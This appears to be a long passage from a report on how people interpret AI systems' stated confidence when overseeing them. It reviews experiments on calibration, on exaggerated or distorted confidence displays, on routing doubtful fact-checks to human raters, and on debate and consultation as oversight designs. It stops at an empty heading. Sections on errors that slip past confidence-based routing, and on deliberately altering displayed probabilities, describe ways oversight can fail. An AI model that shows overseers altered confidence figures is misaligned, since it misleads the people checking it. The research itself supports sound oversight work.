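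This inflation does harm because jurors rely heavily on a witness's confidence. In the late 1980s, Brian Cutler, Steven Penrod and colleagues varied ten facts about a witness and a line-up in a videotaped mock trial. Mock jurors paid little attention to several facts that affect how reliable an identification is, such as whether the robber had worn a disguise, but they did respond to whether the witness said she was 80% or 100% confident.

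Brandon Garrett's *Convicting the Innocent* (2011) examined 161 trials in which eyewitnesses had identified people whom DNA later cleared. In 57% of them, the witness admitted at the trial to having been unsure at first. So jurors in many of these trials could have known about the early doubt, and they convicted anyway. The figure doesn't measure how often witnesses who were unsure at first are wrong, because every defendant in the sample was innocent.

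Police can preserve the useful number, the witness's initial confidence, by recording it at the first identification. The record helps only if jurors give it more weight than the certainty they hear in court, and a witness can persuade them not to. In experiments that Elizabeth Jones, Kipling Williams and Neil Brewer published in 2008, mock jurors were less troubled by a rise in confidence when the witness explained it as a sudden realisation.

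## Whether practice helps, and whether the number should be altered to suit the reader

An overseer may judge thousands of answers from one AI system, whereas most jurors decide a single case and never find out for certain whether they were right. If the overseer finds out which answers were wrong, she could learn from experience how to interpret the system's percentages. A developer who doubts that she will learn this could instead alter the percentages so that someone who misreads them still makes the right decision.

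### Learning from feedback

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, divided 200 people into four groups and had them watch a one-second animation of coloured dots 50 times. Each time, an AI system said which colour had more dots and gave its confidence to the nearest 10%. Participants judged whether the system was right and then saw the answer. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the system's confidence could help participants judge. The system was right half the time in every group, but its confidence followed a different pattern in each.

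| Pattern | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, first 10 trials | Last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People coped with an AI's overconfidence and underconfidence about equally well. They had much more trouble with the reversed pattern, in which high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. In that group, 44% never learned the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. Something like this reversal can happen in practice. For example, GPT-4o was right less often when it said "very likely" than when it said "I think".

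To describe the learning, Li and Steyvers assume that a participant turns the stated confidence c into a perceived chance v that the system is right:

log-odds of v = b + w × (log-odds of c).

The intercept b is the participant's general trust in the system, and the slope w is how strongly she responds to differences in confidence. Platt scaling, which developers use to correct an AI system's confidence, has the same form, so the participants were in effect learning to apply this correction in their heads. After each answer, the model of the participant subtracts v from the outcome (1 if the system was right, 0 if wrong) and adds a fraction of the difference to b. It also adds a fraction of the difference times the log-odds of c to w, so a surprise at 90% confidence can change the slope more than a surprise at 60%.

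On average, participants started with an intercept b of 0.60 and a slope w of 0.69, which means they read a stated 50% as about 65% and a stated 90% as about 89%. If the system then made an error at 90%, the learning rates Li and Steyvers estimated for the overconfident group would lower b to 0.19 and w to 0.59, and participants would read the next stated 90% as only 82%. By the last trial, b in that group averaged −1.9, and participants read a stated 60% as about 32%, down from about 70% at the start. In the reversed group, successful learners ended with a slope of −2.15. The others ended with a slope near zero, so they had stopped using the stated confidence but had not learned to reverse it.

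These results are encouraging, but the task was unusually easy to learn. Participants had to find one cutoff on a very clear signal, and a bad cutoff soon led to visible mistakes. Someone who knew the right cutoff would have been correct 97% of the time. Even the "standard" pattern was far from calibrated, since the system was right about 96% of the time when it showed 60%.

The road-salting students learned less from outcomes, probably because a manager who rightly salts at a 20% chance of freezing sees four wasted trips out of five. An overseer has a similar problem with high-confidence answers. Suppose she checks 20 answers marked 95%. If the label is accurate, she will find at most one error 74% of the time. If only 85% of such answers are right, she will still find at most one error 18% of the time, and could easily go on trusting a label that puts the error rate at a third of its true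 value.

Li and Steyvers also tested people for only one short session and gave them no evidence of their own to combine with the system's. Longer practice does not necessarily bring larger benefits, and some raters' gains from AI assistance faded as they did more of the work.

### Doctors who kept following wrong labels

Practice helped much less in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026). Physicians saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. For each patient, the physicians chose whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were worthless because the drug had the same effect on everybody.

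In an experiment with 105 physicians, 70% of patients who took a drug recovered, compared with 20% of those who did not. In another, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
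| Working drug: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians' choices made it harder for them to notice that the labels were wrong. With the working drug, they treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65% of that group recovered, compared with about 48% of the others. A physician who looked only at recoveries would have thought the labels were right. To check the labels, she had to compare treated patients in the two groups, and to judge the drug she needed untreated patients too. But the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

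That doesn't justify believing the drug's effects differed between labels when it was useless, because recovery rates were then the same for both labels. But Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been partly sensible. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, nobody told them whether the AI system had been validated, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Because the system gave labels rather than probabilities, the study doesn't show how physicians would have responded to a probability.

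An overseer's choices can hide evidence in the same way. In the example of 1,000 answers, the ideal overseer accepts the 800 marked 95% without checking them. If she never hears about them again, she has the same experience whether 40 or 120 of them are wrong. To learn how often answers marked 95% are right, she has to check a random sample of those she would otherwise accept, even though the errors she catches don't, on average, justify the effort of checking. If nobody can establish whether an answer was right, she can't do this, and practice can only make her more comfortable with the number.

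### Exaggerated confidence

If people give an AI system's advice too little weight, a developer can compensate by overstating the system's confidence. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tried this on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, spotting sarcasm and guessing people's incomes. Participants answered, saw advice with a confidence level, and could then change their answers. The advice was the average of earlier participants' responses and was roughly calibrated.

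People changed their responses only about half the time they received advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues built a statistical model of when people changed their responses and by how much, then searched for the way of displaying confidence that would lead to the best final answers. The resulting display moved every confidence level away from 50%, with a large jump even for the least certain advice.

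In a test with new American participants, the exaggerated confidence improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. Among British participants, it raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on paintings and 1.7 on cities. The gains were largest where the advice was much more accurate than unaided people, as on paintings, where the advice was right 90% of the time and unaided people 64%. Exaggeration also makes wrong advice more persuasive, so it would probably reduce accuracy where people are more often right than the system.

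Participants never learned which answers were right, so they could not notice the exaggeration. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their method can mislead people and say it is not suitable for practical use.

### Correcting for how people distort probabilities

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, took the correction from an existing theory. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe choices under risk, holds that people act as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. Its usual formula for the weight people give a probability p is

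w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

With the probability-weighting parameter γ at 0.71, an average for Americans from an international survey, people treat 90% as about 79% and 10% as about 17%. To compensate, Nizri and colleagues applied the inverse of this weighting to the AI's probabilities before displaying them, so a calibrated 80% appeared as more than 90%.

They tested the altered numbers on 150 people who rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity because of rain, and on 175 who rated how likely they were to approve a loan. Each person saw 20 cases and their outcomes. Calibrating the model alone barely changed the correlation between its numbers and people's ratings. Calibrating it and then applying the correction raised that correlation significantly in both tasks. Neither step significantly changed reported trust.

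A higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. A person with a fixed threshold should cancel whenever the chance of rain is above it and go ahead whenever it is below, but the correlation is highest when responses change smoothly with the forecast. The correction also spreads the displayed numbers further apart, which alone tends to raise a correlation when people's responses are noisy. Nizri and colleagues included a group that saw similar numbers with random outcomes. Its correlation was lower, but those people had good reason to stop believing the forecasts.

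The correction could be dangerous for rare errors, because it would show a 5% risk as less than 2%. If accepting an error is 30 times as bad for an overseer as doing a check, she should check any answer with a risk above about 3%. She will accept answers she ought to check if she takes the altered figure literally.

### Confidence fitted to the reader's own

Another adjustment keeps the probability calibrated. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) start from the fact that a probability can be calibrated overall but wrong for cases in which the reader is confident. Suppose a doctor and an AI system assess the same 400 patients. This table gives the share who have a disease for each combination of their assessments, with 100 patients per combination.

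| | AI system gives 60% | AI system gives 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor is unsure | 40% | 90% |
| Doctor is confident | 80% | 70% |

The system is calibrated, because 60% of the patients in the first column and 80% of those in the second have the disease. But when the doctor is confident, the disease is less likely if the system gives a higher number, perhaps because the same misleading feature has raised both her confidence and the system's number. If she should treat patients whose risk is above 75%, then when she is confident she should treat a patient if the system gives 60% but not if it gives 80%, which hardly anyone would think of doing.

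Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a decision maker rational if higher confidence, her own or the system's, never makes her less willing to act. They prove that in some situations no one who is rational in this sense can make the best decisions with calibrated probabilities. The ideal reasoner in Good's theorem could make them, but only if she knew the table.

Their remedy is to calibrate the system separately for each level of the reader's confidence. The confident doctor would then see 80% where she used to see 60%, and 70% where she used to see 80%. These numbers are more informative because they include her judgement. But she has to state that judgement before she sees the number, and must not count it again when she reads the result, as the radiologists tended to do with overlapping evidence.

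The gains so far are small. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025), 703 people played a card game with help from a calibrated AI system. They saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of one drawn at random. The researchers biased which cards people saw to vary how well people's confidence fitted the system's. When people's first guess was poor, those in the better-fitting groups ended with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often, but these groups had also seen different cards. A cleaner comparison kept the cards from the worst-fitting group and corrected only the system's confidence, which raised the rate of best guesses by about two percentage points.

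The adjustment may also make practice more effective. A person with four levels of confidence who works with a system that uses 13 has 52 combinations to learn about. If the two kinds of confidence fit together, she needs to learn only four cutoffs, one for each level of her own. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, 2026) prove that the fit can make learning more efficient. When they replayed data from two earlier experiments, learning algorithms that relied on cutoffs did better than one that treated every combination separately, except on one task where the fit was poor. People may not learn the way these algorithms do, however, and the proof assumes that the outcome is visible whatever the person decides, which is not the case for a bank that refuses a loan and never finds out whether the borrower would have repaid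 it.

### People's own confidence moves too

A correction based on the reader's confidence works only while a given level of confidence keeps the same meaning, and working with an AI system can change that meaning. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people to predict whether individuals earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI system, then 40 more alone. The system was right on 80% of its cases and its confidence averaged 80%, while the participants were right about 64% of the time.

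People's average confidence moved towards the system's while they worked with it and stayed closer to the system's afterwards. This happened whether the system advised them, worked as an equal partner or made the decisions while they watched. The effect was weaker among people who learned after each prediction whether they had been right. More accurate participants were slightly more confident before working with the system, but afterwards confidence had no detectable relation to accuracy.

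The change made most participants' calibration worse. While working with the system, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the system, so moving their confidence towards its level took them further from their own accuracy. Li and colleagues had no group that worked without AI throughout, so it is somewhat unclear how much of the change the system caused.

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) provides a better comparison, because it varied only how the same AI system's predictions appeared. In the study, 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 images, seeing the true answer after each, and then 100 more with the system's predictions, which were right 94% of the time. Finally, they took a test without predictions or feedback.

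One group saw the system's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Another saw calibrated probabilities, most of them below 10% or above 90%. The third saw only "blast" or "non-blast". Seeing the original, cautious probabilities cut the calibration error in people's Brier scores from 0.063 to 0.041. The other groups did not improve, although they had also seen 100 true answers.

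At the start, when novices said they were 90% sure, they were right about two-thirds of the time. After seeing the cautious probabilities, they were right about 77% of the time. They had learned to be less certain in general, which fits the drift that Li and colleagues found, but they had not become noticeably better than the other groups at telling which cells were difficult. A calibrated system that is right 94% of the time has to report very high confidence, so its confidence is a poor example for a novice who is right 70% of the time.

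These results conflict with a policy of exaggerating the system's reported confidence. Exaggeration can help people use good advice better while the system is available, but it may also make them too sure of their own judgement when it is absent. A single display may be unable to improve people's use of advice and also avoid that overconfidence.

### Whether to alter the number

People misread probabilities in different ways, which makes it hard to alter a number to suit its readers. A developer can still reasonably argue that a display is meant to help people make good decisions, and that an accurate number has failed if it predictably leads to a bad one. Engineers design other instruments around the people who read them.

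Suppose a sceptical overseer halves the log-odds of every percentage, so that she reads 95% as 81% and 80% as 67%. A literal overseer takes each percentage at face value. Both have 100 answers with a 95% probability of being correct and 100 with an 80% probability. At the earlier costs of $1 for a check and $10 for an accepted error, both should check any answer they think is less than 90% likely to be correct. To help the sceptic, the developer doubles the log-odds of the reported percentages, which turns 95% into 99.7% and 80% into 94%.

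| | Total cost with honest percentages | Total cost with altered percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical overseer | $200 | $150 |
| Literal overseer | $150 | $250 |

Altering the number saves the sceptic from checking the better answers needlessly, but it leads the overseer who takes the number literally to accept 20 errors among the other answers. Vodrahalli and colleagues used the same alteration for everybody, and Nizri and colleagues used a single value of γ. A developer could fit the display to each person, but would need many of that person's past decisions. Two colleagues discussing the same answer would also then see different probabilities.

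The sceptic's reading of the numbers can also change. If a course in probability persuades her to take percentages at face value, the altered display will cost her $250 instead of $150. If she instead learns from feedback what probability each displayed number corresponds to, as most of Li and Steyvers's participants partly did, she can get her cost down to $150 with either display, so the alteration doesn't help her. She may also start to distrust another system that displays its calibrated numbers unaltered.

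Other people and programs may rely on the same number. A program that accepts answers above a fixed cutoff needs the true probability, and so does an auditor who wants to know how many errors to expect. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* recommends keeping the calibrated probability available and disclosing any version altered for teaching. That works well for a training exercise, but in a live decision disclosure may remove the benefit. An overseer who knows how the developer altered the number can undo the alteration, while one who doesn't is relying on a false figure.

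## Showing raters the AI system's confidence, or routing cases by it

A developer who doubts that people will use a probability well can leave it unaltered and have a program use it to decide which cases people see. She can then choose whether to show those people the number too. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both ideas on a real oversight task, checking whether sentences written by a chatbot are true.

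### The task and the AI fact-checker

The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence, and Jain and colleagues treated their majority verdict as the truth. The raters under test came from an online recruitment site and were chosen for general competence, not for skill at fact-checking. They could search the web, and they gave each sentence about five ratings.

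The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to work in steps. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim, and rated the whole sentence "accurate" or "inaccurate".

The system's confidence was the share of sampled runs that agreed with the most common verdict. The researchers ran the system 50 times on each sentence and discarded the runs that broke the required format, which left 33 on average. With only two possible verdicts, confidence could not fall below 50%. It matched the system's accuracy fairly well, so this experiment comes close to testing what people can do with calibrated confidence.

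### What routing gained

The AI system alone judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time (84.7% according to the paper's appendix). Jain and colleagues then accepted the AI system's verdict whenever its confidence was above 62%, and used the raters' majority verdict for the other 280 sentences. This combination was right 89.3% of the time, significantly more often than the AI system alone.

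The whole gain comes from those 280 doubtful sentences, where the AI system was right 60.5% of the time and the raters 71.3%. The difference is about 30 sentences, or 1.6% of the 1,918. If the doubtful sentences got the average number of ratings, people made about 1,500 ratings, or 50 for each error removed.

In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, checking an answer always revealed any error, so the cutoff depended only on costs, but these raters often made mistakes. If all errors are equally bad, a sentence should go to the raters only when they are more likely than the AI system to be right about it. As the system's confidence fell, its accuracy fell faster than theirs, so the best cutoff is roughly the confidence level at which the two are equally accurate. More accurate raters would justify a higher cutoff. The same comparison left most of the radiology cases to the AI system.

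Jain and colleagues chose 62% because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences, so the rule would probably do slightly worse on new ones. But a range of cutoffs below 74% did better than the AI system alone, so the gain doesn't depend on choosing exactly 62%.

### The errors that nobody sees

About 125 of the AI system's errors were above the cutoff. Jain and colleagues don't report this number, but it follows from their percentages. The system got 12.3% of all 1,918 sentences wrong, or about 236, including 39.5% of the 280 doubtful ones, or about 111.

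| AI system's confidence | Sentences | AI system's errors | Errors left after routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% or lower | 280 | 111 | 80 |
| Above 62% | 1,638 | 125 | 125 |
| Total | 1,918 | 236 | 205 |

So more than half of the AI system's errors were in sentences that no rater would see. Even if raters had judged all 280 doubtful sentences perfectly, the combination would have been right only 93.5% of the time. Raising the cutoff would show raters more of the errors, but with these raters a cutoff much above 74% did no better than the AI system alone, because they would have introduced at least as many errors as they corrected.

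Even a calibrated system makes some errors at high confidence, and most of the sentences were in that group, so these errors don't mean that the confidence was badly calibrated. But when confidence is based on sampling, the hidden errors are ones that the model makes repeatedly. Asking the model for its confidence has a different weakness. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that equivalent ways of asking can change the number enough to move an answer across a cutoff.

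The errors that sampling hides may share a cause. If many websites repeat a myth, the AI fact-checker may approve it in nearly every run, and a chatbot trained on the approved sentences will learn the myth. An overseer could look for such errors in a random sample of accepted verdicts, where about eight in every 100 would be wrong. But she would need better checkers than these raters, because someone who misjudges a quarter of sentences will often disagree with the AI system when it is right, making the few real errors hard to pick out.

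### What to show the raters

The people who receive the doubtful sentences can work alone or see some of what the AI system found. Jain and colleagues compared ten groups of raters. One group had no help. Eight saw different combinations of the AI system's search results, quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence. The last group saw one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not. Confidence appeared as a label and a percentage, such as "low (65%)". The researchers told raters who saw a percentage that they could treat it as the chance that the system's verdict was right.

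This table shows the accuracy of individual raters in three of the groups on the 280 doubtful sentences. The 45% was calculated from the other figures in its row.

| What raters saw | When the AI verdict was right | When it was wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI system | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

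Search results with selected quotations were the only display that significantly improved overall accuracy. They helped when the AI system's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong, perhaps because a search that misled the system could still turn up a quotation that helped a rater reach the right verdict. Neither search results without the quotations nor the opposing arguments made much difference. The arguments were so long that many raters may have ignored them.

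Adding the reasoning and verdict made raters much more accurate when the system was right and much less accurate when it was wrong. Raters who saw only the verdict and its confidence were also significantly less accurate when the verdict was wrong. The published regression implies their accuracy on those sentences fell from about 61% to about 53%.

Jain and colleagues conclude that raters rely too much on a verdict when it comes with either reasoning or a confidence figure, but the evidence against the confidence figure is weaker than this suggests. Raters who saw only the verdict also did worse when it was wrong, though not significantly, and Jain and colleagues report no direct test of whether adding the confidence figure increased the harm. Among raters who saw the reasoning, the harm was slightly smaller with the confidence figure than without it. The verdict and the reasoning probably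 caused most of the harm, and the low confidence figure did not prevent it.

A careful rater would not have been misled so often. Suppose a rater is two-thirds sure that a sentence is accurate, and the AI system labels it inaccurate with 60% confidence. If the two rely on separate evidence and accurate sentences are as common as inaccurate ones, her odds of 2 to 1 fall to 1.33 to 1, or a 57% chance that the sentence is accurate. She should change her verdict only if the system's confidence is higher than hers.

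The percentage also gave these raters little new information, because it had already been used to route the sentences. It ranged only from 50% to 62% across the 280 sentences, too narrow a range to separate good verdicts from bad ones. Developers who route cases by confidence therefore add little by also showing people the confidence.

Jain and colleagues repeated the test of search results and quotations with more ratings for each sentence, so they could use majority verdicts. Routing then reached 91.3% accuracy, which implies that the raters judged 85% of the doubtful sentences correctly. Some of this improvement may have come from practice, because people who had done the task before could take part. The 125 hidden errors made up three-quarters of those that remained.

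Paying raters for accuracy made little difference. Some raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Without help, they were right 68.9% of the time, compared with 67.3% for raters not offered the bonus. The AI system's reasoning and verdict still misled them when the verdict was wrong. Quotations no longer helped significantly for raters offered the bonus.

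### When the raters had more practice

The benefit of the quotations disappeared in a later wave, when Jain and colleagues opened the task to everyone in their pool, including people who had practised on it or on similar tasks. Without help, these raters were right about 74.1% of the doubtful sentences. Search results and quotations made no significant difference to their accuracy, and seeing all the assistance, including the AI's confidence, lowered it to 70.0%.

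| Who judged the doubtful sentences in the later wave | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| Raters without help | 90.3% |
| Raters with search results and quotations | 90.5% |
| Raters who saw everything except the confidence | 89.3% |
| Raters who saw everything | 88.9% |

Better raters can lose more accuracy by following an adviser that is right only 60.5% of the time. Individual raters who saw everything except the confidence did not do significantly worse than those without help, so the confidence figure may have added to the harm. But the difference between the displays with and without confidence was small, and it was reversed in the earlier test on wrong verdicts.

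A developer therefore can't test a display once and assume it will keep helping. The developer may also have to change the cutoff, which worked best at about 70% with these more accurate raters. Gemini 1.5 Pro is now an old model, and a stronger one would change both results again.

### Uncertainty about words and steps

An overseer can't tell from a single percentage which part of a long answer to check. Developers can instead mark uncertainty inside the answer, but this can have unintended effects. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, each with an AI system's answer. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links in the answer or search the web before they decided.

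One group saw no sign of uncertainty. Another saw a single score for the whole answer, and a third saw a diagram with a score for each step in the reasoning. The fourth saw words highlighted in red, with darker highlighting for words the model had been less likely to write.

Participants who saw red shading agreed with the AI system 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% in the group that saw no uncertainty. Agreement rose by about six percentage points for both right and wrong answers. Half of the answers were wrong, so the gains and losses cancelled out and accuracy did not improve. Participants may have taken unshaded words as confirmed, but a model can be very likely to write a false word, so the absence of red is weak evidence that a statement is true.

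The diagram of reasoning steps didn't change how often people agreed with the AI system, but it made them check less. People who saw it followed links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group that saw no uncertainty, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. It showed only the model's confidence in its own steps, so it couldn't replace an outside source. Accuracy didn't fall, probably because outside checks weren't much use on questions this hard. One participant who reported checking carefully and being very confident got only half of the answers right. On easier questions, where a search would reveal the error, checking less could lead people to accept more wrong answers.

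The single score had the mildest effect. It slightly lowered people's confidence in their own answers without significantly changing how often they checked or agreed with the AI system.

The experiment can't show whether calibrated uncertainty would have the same effects, because Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used the kind of numbers that current systems produce, which are often overconfident. They also obtained the numbers differently for each display, by asking the model for a score or by reading its word probabilities. The results may therefore depend on the source of the numbers or how they looked, as well as on the level of detail.

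### Quiz players who ignored the percentage

People can also be right to ignore a stated confidence. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran a quiz tournament for 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. On one type of question, a team gave its own answer, saw two AI agents' answers with their confidence and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%, compared with 59.4% for an agent picked at random.

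A researcher watched recordings of the games and noted the reasons teams gave when they revised an answer. The analysis covered 682 decisions in which the available answers conflicted and at least one was right. Teams chose an answer that both AI agents shared in about 55% of these decisions and relied on their own knowledge in about a third. They relied on stated confidence in only 11 decisions (about 2%) and were right in about half of them. That is a small sample, but in a broader comparison of cases where people and AI agents disagreed, choosing the answer by the agents' confidence also worked little better than chance.

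The agents came from different builders, so their confidence figures were not directly comparable. In one case, an agent gave the wrong chemical element with 93% confidence while the other gave the right one with 87%. Teams may have been influenced by the confidence figures without mentioning them, and nobody varied them at random, so the study is better evidence about these agents' confidence than about how people respond to it.

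The teams learned more from the agents' records. On another type of question, agents could answer without asking the team, and a team could silence an agent it didn't trust. An agent's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether its team silenced it, and eight of the nine teams gained points by silencing agents. When two agents disagreed, teams picked the right one 27% of the time early in the tournament and 75% of the time later.

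Agreement from one agent could still mislead a team. When one agent repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team kept its wrong answer in 20 of 31 cases. An overseer who asks several AI systems for an opinion could make the same mistake, especially if the systems learned from similar data and share errors.

### Where displayed confidence has helped

Some earlier experiments had more encouraging results. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict whether individuals earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI system's confidence was well calibrated and ranged from 50% to 100%. After every prediction, participants learned whether they and the system had been right. People who saw the system's confidence relied on the system more when that confidence was above 80%, but not when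 it was lower. Those who didn't see it relied on the system about equally at every confidence level.

This is how people should respond to confidence, yet their final predictions were no more accurate. Participants alone were right 65% of the time and the AI system 75%, and the system was more accurate than they were even when its confidence was lowest. They could tell when to doubt it but had no better prediction of their own to use instead. By contrast, the fact-checkers at Google DeepMind had more information than the AI system about the doubtful sentences, but in the main test they saw only confidence figures from the low end of the scale.

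As with exaggerated confidence, a display that simply makes people follow the AI system more often helps only when the system is more accurate than they are. On yes-or-no questions, this means it is right in more than half of its disagreements with them. Zhang and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan's 2019 study of deception, in which people were right 51% of the time and the AI system 87%. Information about the system made people accept more of its advice, right or wrong, so their accuracy rose. On the 280 doubtful sentences, the AI system was less accurate than the raters, so the same increase in trust would lower their accuracy.

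Hedged language has helped in at least one experiment. In a 2024 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, which Villavicencio and colleagues describe, people relied less on wrong answers that began "I'm not sure, but...". An impersonal statement of uncertainty worked less well. Readers can see from a hedge like this that they should be careful, without comparing a percentage with a threshold.

Showing people evidence they can judge for themselves has a more consistent record than showing them the system's confidence. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI system's verdict on a claim or do more research. Everyone saw the system's certainty as a percentage and could open the documents behind its verdict. Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as their most useful source of information, whether the system's certainty was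 high or low. The percentage did affect how confident they felt in their own decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that appears to cover the same experiment, reports that this confidence averaged about 5.9 out of 7 when the system was certain and 5.6 when it was not.

The quiz players also made better use of explanations that cited specific clues from the question. A review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), describes an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while citing sources was associated with less reliance on wrong ones. But sources are useful as evidence only if people read them, and in one earlier study participants opened a source only 22–28% of the time. The fact-checkers who benefited from quotations could see them on the screen without opening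 anything.

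## What each oversight design asks of its overseers

Sending doubtful sentences to fact-checkers is one way to divide work between an AI system and people. AI safety researchers have proposed others, and in each, people handle a different part of the four steps from a stated probability to a decision.

| Design | Where a probability enters | What people do | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
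| Debate or consultation | The person forms one after reading arguments | Weigh the evidence and decide every question | Truth is easier to argue for than falsehood |
| Judge model that passes on doubtful cases | The judge model gives its confidence in each verdict | Set the cutoff, and often decide the doubtful cases | The judge model is unsure when it is wrong |
| Guardrail with a limit | The guardrail estimates the chance that an action does harm | Define harm and set the limit | Very small probabilities are accurate |

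### Debate and consultation

In a debate, two copies of a capable model argue for opposite answers, and a person who may not be able to answer the question alone decides between them. In a consultation, one model argues for one answer. The models don't have to say how confident they are. The person estimates the probability herself, so most of her job is the third step, combining evidence.

In studies by Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) and Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024), human judges did better with debate than with consultation, in which a single model argues for one answer. But the consultant was a weak rival because it argued for the right answer only half the time. Khan's team also found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate. In practice, a model usually argues for the answer it favours, and a good model is usually right, so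 a judge can do well by agreeing. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, knew of no published test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which an oversight method had beaten consultation where the model argues for the answer it favours.

The researchers ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants gave a probability for their answer, questioned a chatbot, and then gave a new probability. They knew that the chatbot was usually but not always right. Its direct answers were right on three questions out of four. After the conversations, participants were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better to accept the chatbot's direct answer every time.

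The conversations helped people tell good answers from bad ones, but not well enough to keep them from moving towards the bad ones. Participants moved towards the chatbot's answer by 1.51 on the log-odds scale when it was right, enough to go from 50% to 82%, and by 0.80 when it was wrong, enough to go from 50% to 69%.

Half of the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate. They followed the chatbot less and were more accurate when it was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly better. Their Brier scores were worse, probably because the other participants trusted the chatbot more and it was usually right.

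Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer even though the chatbot's direct answer was wrong. In 20, the chatbot simply changed its answer. In 40, the participant drew out contradictions, pieced together the right answer by asking several questions, or both. Looking for contradictions would not work against a model that is consistently wrong or one that deceives competently.

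The second experiment gave people more time and outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They gave a probability before seeing GPT-4's answer and argument, another after reading them, and a third after about 20 minutes of online research. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Participants were right 74% of the time after their research, or 73% if they also had research suggestions written by GPT-4. Ten people who did the research without AI help also averaged 73%, and two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main experiment.

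Researching GPT-4's answers made participants more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong, and a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent this. On average, new evidence about a false claim should lower an ideal reasoner's confidence in it, because findings that count against a claim turn up more often when it is false. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants took support for any of GPT-4's statements as support for its conclusion. An argument for a wrong answer can contain many true statements, and a person who checks those first will find support for them.

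A calibrated "75%" beside every answer would have given participants a better starting point, but it could not have shown them which answers to doubt, because the figure is the same for all of them. Even with more informative figures, participants would have had to judge the evidence without leaning towards the model's answer, which is hard for anyone who already knows that answer. An evaluator deciding whether a successful model is safe may likewise expect a "yes" before the debate begins.

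An earlier experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022) was more encouraging, because people who chatted with a model did better than either people or the model alone. But when Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the results for its factual questions, they found that people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have done well by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest, which works only while people know things that the model doesn't.

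### Judge models that pass on doubtful cases

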